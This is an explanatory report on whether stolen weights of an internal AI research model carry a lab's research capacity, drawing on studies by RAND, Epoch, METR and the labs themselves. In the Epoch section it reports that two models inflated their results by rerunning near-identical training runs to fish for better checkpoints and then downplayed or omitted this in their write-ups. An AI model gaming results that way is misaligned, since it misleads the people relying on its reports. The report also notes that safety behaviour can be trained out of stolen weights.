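# Does an internal AI research model amount to a portable copy of a lab's research capacity?

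## What is an internal research model, and what would a copy of it contain?

An internal research model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer uses internally to do or speed up its own AI research, whether or not it releases the model. Some of these models may have been trained on the company's own code, notes and experiment records. A trained model is a file, so anyone with sufficient access could steal a copy. The thief might then have the company's research capacity, meaning the rate at which it can produce better AI systems, or might have only one part of that capacity, worth little without the company's computers, data and staff.

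### How a model comes to do research

The kind of system at issue here is a large language model, a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Engineers choose the form of the calculation, called its architecture, in advance. Training then sets the values of the numbers inside it, called weights, of which there are often hundreds of billions or more. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast body of text through the model in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in a way that would have improved the predictions. Post-training further adjusts the same weights using more selective material: worked examples, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and programming problems where a computer can check the result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from over 100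 experts, that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training.

Running the finished model is called inference. The weights normally stay fixed while the model runs, so nothing it reads during a job alters the file. The amount of computing power used for each answer can vary, however. Bengio and colleagues attribute large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computation. The same file can therefore perform better for an owner with many chips than for one with few.

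On its own, a model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent by giving the model its instructions, storing notes between steps, and running the commands the model writes, for example to open a file or start a program.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a different ordering of the training data would help. The model suggests several orderings and writes the code for each. The harness submits the code to the company's computing cluster, which trains small test models for some hours. The model then reads the results, drops the orderings that did worse and proposes the next round. People may only set the question and judge the final answer, or may step in at every stage. Either way, the model supplies the ideas, code and interpretation, and the company supplies the chips, the data and the record of earlier attempts.

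In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) count two things as internal use: running unreleased models, and running released ones with enhanced capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, typically use their best systems internally for weeks or months before any release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the gap between internal and public models may widen, because a company that sold a model that materially speeds up AI research would be helping its competitors. They also expect such models to need extensive access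 to code, training infrastructure and computing power. The lab grants that access when it deploys the model, so a thief who copied the model file would not get it.

### Inside and outside the file

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes a model's weights as effectively a single computer file. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, about the capacity of a portable drive.

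The arrangement of the numbers in the file reveals most of the architecture, such as how many layers the model has and how wide they are. Someone without the configuration file would have to work out a few remaining settings by trial and error. Facts, programming skill, problem-solving habits and the tendency to refuse certain requests are all spread across the same numbers, and nobody can yet produce a full list of them by inspection. The refusals would do little to stop a thief. Delaney and colleagues point out that someone with the weights can train the safety behaviour away, and that company insiders sometimes use "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safeguards.

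| Item | In the copied file? | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Run or retrain them on their own chips |
| Architecture | Mostly, by implication | Recover the missing settings |
| Skills, facts and habits | Yes, as far as training instilled them | Draw on them by using the model |
| Harness | No | Write or adapt another |
| Code repositories, internal documents, experiment logs | No, apart from what the model learned from them | Rebuild them or do without |
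| Training data | No, apart from memorised passages | Collect or generate new data |
| Chips | No | Buy, rent or already own them |
| Staff and working practice | No | Hire people and build up experience |

The company's own know-how can be in the weights or outside them. Suppose staff ask a model why a certain kind of training run keeps failing. If the harness lets the model search the experiment log, it may find an entry from the previous year and answer correctly, even though the explanation was never in the weights. The entry was in the model's context only for that session. A stolen copy of the model without access to the log would have to guess. If the developer had trained the model on the log, the copy might answer correctly anywhere, but it might not, because a model retains some of its training data and loses a good deal.

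Someone watching the model work inside the company could not easily tell these cases apart, since the answer on the screen is the same. So a model's performance in its own lab is weak evidence of what a copy could do elsewhere. The division can also shift over time, because a developer may train the next model on records of such sessions. Know-how that the earlier model had to look up then becomes part of the next model's weights.

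### Weights and algorithmic insights

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has treated this kind of know-how as something to protect in its own right. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that make AI systems materially better, for instance in efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition covers the whole life of a model, from architectures and ways of cleaning data to post-training techniques and methods for running a finished model more cheaply or getting better work out of it, including harnesses. It excludes computing power, raw datasets, general knowledge that is already public, and the weights themselves.

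These insights account for a large part of the field's progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year from the same chips.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then compare what a thief gains from stolen weights and from stolen insights. Stolen weights are a working product that the thief can run, adapt with some further training and profit from without doing any research. A stolen insight is a method that may improve every model the thief builds afterwards, which is why they rate some insights as strategically more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had obtained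 this technique before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made each later language model much more usable. They add that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without these could still sell it to someone better equipped.

A model trained on a lab's insights is a set of weights that can also contain those insights. Weights fall outside the definition of an insight, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include them among the places where an insight can reside, and note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. This is true of any model to some degree, because the weights reveal its architecture. A model trained on internal documents may also be able to explain or apply methods that leave no visible trace in its structure. RAND's protection scheme accounts for this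 overlap between weights and insights. Securing insights begins with securing the weights of the underlying models, and from the second of the scheme's five levels upward, it also includes control over the use of insights as training data.

The distinction between using a model and being able to build models also weakens when the model is used to build other models. Unlike a customer-service chatbot, which answers customers, a good enough research model produces new insights, so whoever steals its weights can immediately use them to make further progress. How much progress depends on how much of the research the model can do and on what else the research needs, and people disagree about both.

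### Two views and a test

The portability view is that a research model trained on a lab's own work carries most of the lab's research capacity. The view builds on an argument about model weights in general. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI-related threats, quotes RAND's earlier reasoning that weights "uniquely represent the result of many different costly and challenging prerequisites", including computing power, processed data and algorithmic work. *Certified Safe* goes further and calls access to the weights functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself.

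The case is stronger for a model that does research. Training has condensed the lab's records into its weights, perhaps including unpublished dead ends that a newcomer would spend months rediscovering. A copy may hold pieces of what everyone at the lab remembers, while a departing engineer takes only one person's memory of one part of the work. Whoever holds the copy can also run as many instances at once as their chips allow, then train it further on new results. Delaney and colleagues list several things adversaries could do with stolen weights, including automating the adversaries' own AI research.

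The complementary-assets view is that a lab's decisive advantages are its computing power, infrastructure, data and working practice, which a file of weights does not contain. In machine learning, coming up with ideas is much easier than finding out which ones work, which takes experiments. If a model proposes a hundred good experiments, someone who can run five of them is still no match for a lab that can run them all. Much of the model's apparent skill may also come from the logs it searches, the tests that catch its errors and the colleagues who notice that a result looks wrong. RAND's condition on stolen recipes would then apply to a stolen research model as well. A copy also captures the model at only one point in time, while the lab goes on to train a successor on results that the thief never sees.

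Both sides can accept that stolen weights are valuable. The claim of equivalence in *Certified Safe* is plausible for using the finished model, but a company that trained the model itself would also have the code, the data, the failed runs and a team with experience of training it. The two sides disagree about how much those matter for the next model, and how much of them the weights already contain.

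One test puts the two views on a common scale: with a copy and its own resources, how close would the holder come to the lab's rate of progress, and for how long? As a fraction,

share of the gap closed = (holder's rate with the copy − holder's rate before) ÷ (lab's rate − holder's rate before).

Suppose an outside firm makes as much progress in a year as the lab makes in four months. If a copy of the lab's model raises that to six months' worth, it closes two months of an eight-month gap, or a quarter. The portability view predicts a fraction near one, and the complementary-assets view predicts one near zero. For a rival that already keeps pace with the lab, the fraction means little, and the number of months gained is the better measure.

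The test distinguishes faster progress from a one-time catch-up. Suppose the same firm's best model is a year behind the lab's, and the theft brings it level. The firm has gained a great deal, but most of that gain happens only once. If it still makes four months' worth of the lab's progress each year, the lab will be eight months ahead again a year later. If the rate rises to six months' worth, the lab's lead will be six months.

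How long a copy's advantage lasts needs a separate estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight's shelf life in terms of how soon better methods supersede it and how soon others discover it independently, and both apply to know-how inside a model. The holder of a research model may also extend the advantage by using the model to build a successor. If that successor matches the lab's next model, the holder keeps the advantage. Otherwise, the advantage fades as the lab makes further progress.

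### The public record of theft

No known case allows anyone to measure these quantities. As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked adequate defences against state-backed hackers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), an account of that report, described theft of weights as a danger but mentioned no instance of it. The absence of a public case is limited evidence that no theft has occurred, since a victim may not notice that its weights were copied or may choose not to disclose it.

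Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs models for other companies and is not a frontier developer, disclosed two breaches in October 2026. The earlier one affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Secrets" here means credentials that grant access to systems. In the later one, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. An incomplete model may well be a set of partly trained weights, so criminals have probably come close to this kind of asset. Nothing in either account suggests that they obtained a frontier lab's research model.

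Distillation, another way to copy a model, is much better documented. A developer puts large numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. US security agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The distiller gets an imitation of the behaviour it sampled, not the original weights. It also needs access to the model, which a developer doesn't offer outsiders if it keeps a research model entirely in-house.

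## How does a lab's know-how get into the weights, and how much of it?

The weights of most models may hold little about how to do AI research. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on attackers' motives, Banerjee argues that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else" about a lab's methods. He makes an exception for models trained on the lab's internal documents and models whose weights keep changing as they work, because a thief could get trade secrets out of them by asking.

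A reader of the post replied that current models do not explain how their makers built them, and doubted that the relevant documents are in the training data. That may be true of models sold to the public, since a developer has a strong reason to keep its secrets out of a product. It has less reason to keep them out of a model that only its staff use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow training on sensitive insights only for models that stay inside the same security boundary. Banerjee's exception could therefore cover internal research models even if it covers no public ones. Whether it does depends on what labs train on and how much of it the models retain.

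### What labs have disclosed

Google has the longest public record of training models on its own engineering work. Langley (2024), in *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose'*, reported on leaked documents about a coding model Google had built for its own staff. According to the documents, Goose was descended from Gemini, Google's main family of models, and trained on "25 years of engineering expertise at Google". It could answer questions about Google's own technologies and write code with its internal tools. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* describes earlier training data of the same kind: logs of individual edits, build results, code reviews and the fixes that followed them.

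*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which came two years after Goose, gives a much fuller account. It describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini that Google trained further on about a trillion tokens of internal engineering data. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average about four characters of English.) In a blind comparison involving more than 29,000 developers, the customised model needed 23 per cent fewer iterations than the standard one, and its code had a survival rate about 17 per cent higher.

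So at least one leading developer does train a model on its own work at very large scale, and the training helps, but it is less clear what this means for research capacity. Google's data fall into six categories: code changes with their review discussions, internal documentation, faults and their fixes, ordinary code, performance logs, and timelines of how engineers moved between tools. None is specifically a record of AI experiments, though the code and design documents may include some. Much of the material also concerns systems that exist only at Google, including a shared codebase of billions of lines, and knowing how to navigate them is of little use to a thief who doesn't have them. Kini and colleagues also don't compare their model with a standard one that can search the same documents, so it is unknown how much better it is to put the knowledge in the weights than to look it up.

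Meta has tried to capture its employees' work more directly. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, which logged staff keystrokes and mouse clicks as training data. The stated aim was to build agents for "everyday tasks using computers" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*), so research know-how was not the target. More than 1,500 workers signed a petition against the programme. Meta later suspended it after an internal leak exposed the collected data across the company, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has also asked thousands of engineers to use its coding agent, MetaCode, and to submit a correction whenever it makes a mistake. A Meta vice president credited this feedback with improving the latest version, Mann reported in *How Meta Plans to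 Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have published nothing comparable. Neither is known to have said whether it trains models on its own research code, notes or experiment records, so outsiders cannot tell whether the portability view describes any model at either company.

### Four routes into the weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a single training recipe can exist simultaneously as code, internal documentation and knowledge in its developers' heads. A lab can train a model directly on the code and documents, but it can capture what developers know only through the traces they leave when they work. Tacit knowledge, the skill people use but have not written down, therefore gets into the weights partially at best.

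The simplest route is **continued pretraining**, in which the developer takes a model already trained on public text and trains it further to predict the next token in internal code, design documents and experiment reports. To predict a configuration file well, the model has to learn which settings usually appear together, so it picks up the lab's vocabulary, conventions and typical choices along with plain facts. It tends to lose anything the documents mention only once. It may also fail to learn which documents were right. If one memo recommends a method and another withdraws the recommendation a year later, the model is trained to predict both, and nothing in training marks the first as obsolete unless the second refers to it.

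New training can also damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, Kini and colleagues at Google trained a saved intermediate version of Gemini on the internal data and did the later fine-tuning afterwards, which kept more of the model's general reasoning ability.

**Fine-tuning on researchers' work** trains a model on pairs of a situation and what a skilled person did about it. When a Google reviewer objects to a piece of code, for example, the company's records hold the original code, the comment and the corrected version. The model is given the first two and trained to produce the change. Google gets other pairs from its editing software, which records a series of snapshots as an engineer works. If the program fails to build at the second snapshot and builds at the fifth, the edits in between are the fix. This yields millions of examples that nobody has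 to label by hand. An AI lab could do the same with its training runs by pairing the log of an unstable run with the change that stabilised it.

Examples like these teach procedures and some judgement, since they show what experienced people chose to do in thousands of cases. They omit the options those people rejected. Google fills part of this gap by generating a plausible sequence of searches, file openings and reasoning steps for each historical change, but the engineer may have taken a different path and perhaps lost a week on an idea that failed. To teach a model what didn't work, a lab would also have to train on its failed experiments, and a dataset of accepted changes contains few of them.

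**Reinforcement learning** trains the model on scores instead of examples. The model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. A lab could give the model an old version of its training code, ask for a faster one and measure the speed. It could also describe two of its past experiments and ask which worked better, since it already has the results. This second task trains the model's judgement about what to try, more directly than any document does, and a rival without the same results could not set it.

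A score does not show why an attempt succeeded or failed. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, so the grades from a million attempts carry at most 125 kilobytes. That can change a model's habits a great deal while adding very few facts. Each attempt must also use little enough compute to be repeated many times. A model cannot attempt an experiment thousands of times if each attempt occupies thousands of chips for a week, so judgement about the largest training runs is the hardest kind to teach by this method.

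**Training on earlier agents' transcripts** can teach facts and procedures together, since a transcript contains what the agent looked up as well as its plan, commands and results. There is little doubt that such data is useful. xAI spent months training a coding model directly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. But a developer that keeps only the successful transcripts gives the next model little practice in recognising a failing approach, and the model still trains on any errors that nobody caught. There is little public evidence about labs using this method on their own research, and Kini and colleagues' account covers only work by humans.

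### How much room there is

The weights of a large model could hold far more text than a research staff writes. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. A staff of 2,000 who each wrote 1,000 words every working day would need more than a year to produce a billion tokens of internal text. At around four bytes per token, that text would take up 4 gigabytes, less than one per cent of the model's capacity.

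To get their figure, Morris and colleagues trained small models on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each token came from a list of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits. The researchers calculated how much the trained model shortened a description of the data, and counted the saving as memorised information. As they enlarged the dataset, the saving grew and then levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of weights. Doubling the precision of each weight raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

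The largest model in that experiment had about 20 million weights, so applying the result to a trillion weights means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. Other methods also give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work with invented facts that found about 2 bits per weight, and a random-data test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, a trillion weights could hold about 100 gigabytes, 25 times the size of the billion tokens.

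Space could run short in two cases. The first is a corpus like Google's. A trillion tokens is about 4 terabytes of raw text, nine times the capacity of a trillion-weight model by the 3.6-bit estimate. Text compresses well, but the weights also have to hold everything the model learned from public data, so they could not keep all the detail. The second is fine-tuning in which the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports about 2 bits per adapter weight in one model, which may be an underestimate. At that rate, an adapter with 100 million weights would store 25 megabytes, or about six million tokens of raw text. Kini and colleagues rejected adapters for their trillion tokens because the adapters lacked the capacity.

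Competition from other data is a more common problem than lack of capacity. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until their capacity is full, then increasingly replace that detail with general patterns. Their formula predicts that for modern models, which train on a hundred or more tokens per weight, a standard test of whether an average passage was in the training data would do no better than guessing. A research memo that appears once among trillions of tokens of web text would probably leave almost no recoverable trace. For the model to retain the memo, the lab has to give it more influence than its share of the data, usually by repeating it or saving it for a late stage of training.

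### What it takes to teach a model a document

Repeating the same text also has limits. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) notes that large models can easily learn to reproduce a small set of documents in full, but reproducing a document is different from answering questions about it. In each of two 2026 experiments, researchers trained models with 7 to 8 billion weights on a set of documents, then asked them questions about the documents without giving them access to the text.

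| Material | Correct before training | After training on the original text | After training on varied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM manual on storage systems | 25.6% | 29.7% | 43.5% |
| IBM manual on a container platform | 11.8% | 14.6% | 20.8% |
| Details of 24 invented companies | 6.8% | 13.6% | 26.4% |
| 200 Wikipedia passages | 31.3% | – | 91.3% |
| 265 long passages | 39.3% | – | 57.0% |

The manuals and companies come from Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, a study at IBM. The manuals are the closest match here to a lab's internal documents, and ordinary continued pretraining on them added only three or four percentage points. Niche documents seldom repeat a fact or word it in more than one way, so a model that sees the same page many times learns little beyond its exact wording. With the invented companies, error on held-out questions stopped falling within seven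 passes and then rose sharply. To counter this, the researchers replaced a random selection of the input tokens with other tokens on each pass and left the correct answers alone, so that the model never saw quite the same page twice. On the company data, a version of this method that blanked out tokens beat ordinary training on nine times as much rephrased text.

*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used far more computation. A model rewrote each of the 200 Wikipedia passages up to 3,200 times, following seven instructions, such as to list the key concepts, draw out the implications, write a case study or explain the passage as a teacher would. The rewrites came to 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the originals. After training on them, the model did as well without the passages as it had done with the passages in front of it. Variety mattered here too. A model that earlier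 researchers had trained specially for rewriting produced more repetitive text, and accuracy with its rewrites stalled at 74 per cent.

Results were worse for the 265 longer passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens each, closer to the length of a research report. Even after training on rewrites totaling 350 times as much text as the source, the model answered more than four in ten questions wrong. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the right answers were presumably guesses.

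Giving a billion tokens of a lab's internal text the same treatment, with a 4,000-fold expansion, would produce 4 trillion tokens. That is more than a quarter of the 15 trillion that Morris and colleagues cite for one recent 8-billion-weight model. A lab is unlikely to do that much training on its meeting notes, but it could pick out the most important 10 million tokens, about 25,000 pages, and expand only those, to 40 billion. A frontier model might also need less repetition, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites evidence that 7-billion-weight models learn facts considerably better than 1-billion-weight ones. A lab that wants to use this method could therefore do so, but one that simply adds its documents to the training mix should expect the model to retain the gist and lose most of the particulars.

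A model that retains very little of a lab's archive could still contain the few pages that matter most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some of the most transformative insights are compact enough to leak in a casual conversation. A model is most likely to retain widely used methods, because they appear in hundreds of documents, in different words, and in the code. It is less likely to retain a method that the lab restricts to a small team, because few people write about it and the lab may exclude those documents from training.

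### Using a method and describing it

All of these experiments tested whether a model could answer questions, but research requires more than that. A model can act on a method that it cannot state. Reinforcement learning could produce such a model if the training rewarded faster code and did not require an explanation. Training on examples that reflect judgement nobody has put into words could do the same. Shisa AI, an AI company, describes a June 2026 test by the hedge fund Bridgewater, which wanted models to analyse documents as its investors do. The best available models scored around 50 per cent, and stayed under 80 per cent even with detailed instructions from Bridgewater's experts. An openly downloadable model reached 84.7 per cent after further training on examples that the experts had labelled. Bridgewater attributed the limit on what instructions could achieve to judgement that its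 experts could not fully write down. The test did not check whether the trained model could put that judgement into words, but there is no reason to expect that it could when the experts could not.

A model can also describe a method without being able to carry it out. Suppose a lab's guidelines advise lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, when a certain warning sign appears. A model trained on the guidelines many times may reproduce the rule perfectly and still miss the sign in a live log, because nothing in its training rewarded spotting it. Direct evidence for this case is scarcer. Kini and colleagues report that plain text prediction, applied naively to varied engineering tasks, gave disappointing results. They recast much of their data as instructions followed by the correct change, to train the model to make edits as well as to predict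 text about them.

Further training can sometimes close the gap between storing a fact and using it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers had models memorise 100 facts for each of several relations by rote. They then trained the models on a sample of those facts in ordinary wordings, and tested all 100 in wordings new to the models. The two-stage training worked better than simple memorisation, especially when the second stage used a wider range of wordings.

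Asking a model about its lab's methods is an unreliable way to find out how much research capacity it holds. The model may fail to describe a technique it regularly applies, or fluently describe one it cannot use. Even when its answer is plausible, the model may have made it up rather than recalled it.

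## How much research can such a model do without its lab?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has run the test that comes closest to a copy working without its lab. It asked two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had no internet access and 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, about what a server with eight such chips provides in 16 days. Each model had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

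Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement over the existing technique, and Fable 5's achieved none. A more generous count gives Sol 35 per cent, but Sol's method made training much slower, and the 15 per cent figure compares scores after similar running times. Sol's improvement also seems to have come from older methods that it copied.

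Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left out its own. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully. The lab that built the model already employs people who can do that, while a thief would have to find them.

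### What knowing the method adds

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch finished the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both seemed to have memorised details from it. They did better than the older pair, but neither matched the paper's results.

The newer models were also more capable in general, so their higher scores reflect some mixture of knowledge and skill, and don't isolate the value of a method stored in the weights. The way they worked is more revealing, because both had knowledge of SDPO but only Astra made much use of it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched its starting code for the name, so Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. The main novelty in the method it submitted instead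 contributed little to its score.

Epoch also ran a cleaner test by giving Fable 5 the text of the paper. The same model had failed without the paper, so any difference would come from the knowledge in it. Fable 5 still fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye infer that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

These results count against the strongest version of the portability view. A copied model might still fail to reproduce a lab's best unpublished method, even if the method is in its weights and the problem is small enough for one server. But partial success like Astra's would be very useful to a thief with competent engineers, who could complete the work themselves. The stolen model might also be a rival's only source for the method, since there would be no public paper like the one on SDPO.

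A developer could properly measure the value of know-how by training two versions of one model, one on its research records and the other on the same amount of unrelated text, then giving both the same research problems. Google compared its customised Gemini with the standard version in a similar way, but on everyday software work. No lab appears to have published such a test for AI research.

### Skill that travels with the copy

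A copy of a model's weights keeps the model's general skill in programming and experimentation, and models now have a lot of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this skill by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

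METR's human testers and the models attempt the same self-contained tasks, so the scores depend little on inside knowledge of any company's projects and are a fairly good guide to what a copy could do elsewhere. But a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so its owner needs some way to tell which attempts failed.

In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A thief who replaced an older model with a stolen, better one might hope for a similar speed-up on this kind of work. But the pilot covered only one task, and much of research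 has no result as easy to measure as a script's running time.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish, without human help, the research tasks that staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Work given to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
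|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (from August) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (from August) |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not be entirely due to better agents. If researchers delegate the tasks they expect an agent to manage, the 46 per cent figure also overstates the share of all research at this scale that agents could do alone.

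The agents' work also leaves out much of what researchers do. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, high-level planning was still a small part of the agents' work, which was mostly coding, running evaluations, fixing infrastructure and monitoring. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Even a one-sentence intervention can supply the fact about the project that the agent lacked.

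OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount, EconoTimes reported. Those are large shares, but the question was hypothetical, and the team would have kept everything else. The answers reflect the agents' value as an addition to a well-staffed lab, which may be quite different from their value to someone who has little else.

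Google is a useful comparison because its customised Gemini is the best-documented effort to put a company's know-how into a model. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The 88 per cent may include changes where an engineer gave a little guidance out of habit, so it is better read as an upper limit on how often people were essential.

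### Research without a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. The evidence on how well models do this kind of work is more limited and less favourable.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises a July 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two open-ended questions from other researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two projects is a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. But a conventional benchmark would have missed the failure, because the agents' code was not at fault.

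METR found something similar when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Missing knowledge might explain this result, because an evaluation is useful to METR only if it fills a gap in what METR already has, and an outsider would not know where the gaps are. Another METR test points to weak judgement as well. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which takes no knowledge of anybody's project. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

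The newest public models still fall short of the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

### Model 2 and the pace of research at Anthropic

The models that labs keep to themselves may be stronger than any of these. Anthropic disclosed one, "Model 2", in its August 2026 Risk Report. It showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, and Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Staff used it heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, agent work and generating data. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, so on this account, stealing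 Model 2 instead of Mythos 5 would have put a thief ahead by less than one recent generation.

According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic also said in the report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

Anthropic's previous assessment, published in February, had drawn on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR criticised the survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and for counting one missing response as a negative one. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based that conclusion on other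 evidence, including its own tests. It added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. For the same reason, a stolen copy doesn't have to replace a research team to be valuable.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying the question. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on about fifteen interviews and on internal records of benchmarks, compute and staffing. The main measure is how quickly Anthropic's models improve on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributes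 about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

Other choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where models are strongest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of pace due to AI. Anthropic itself wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

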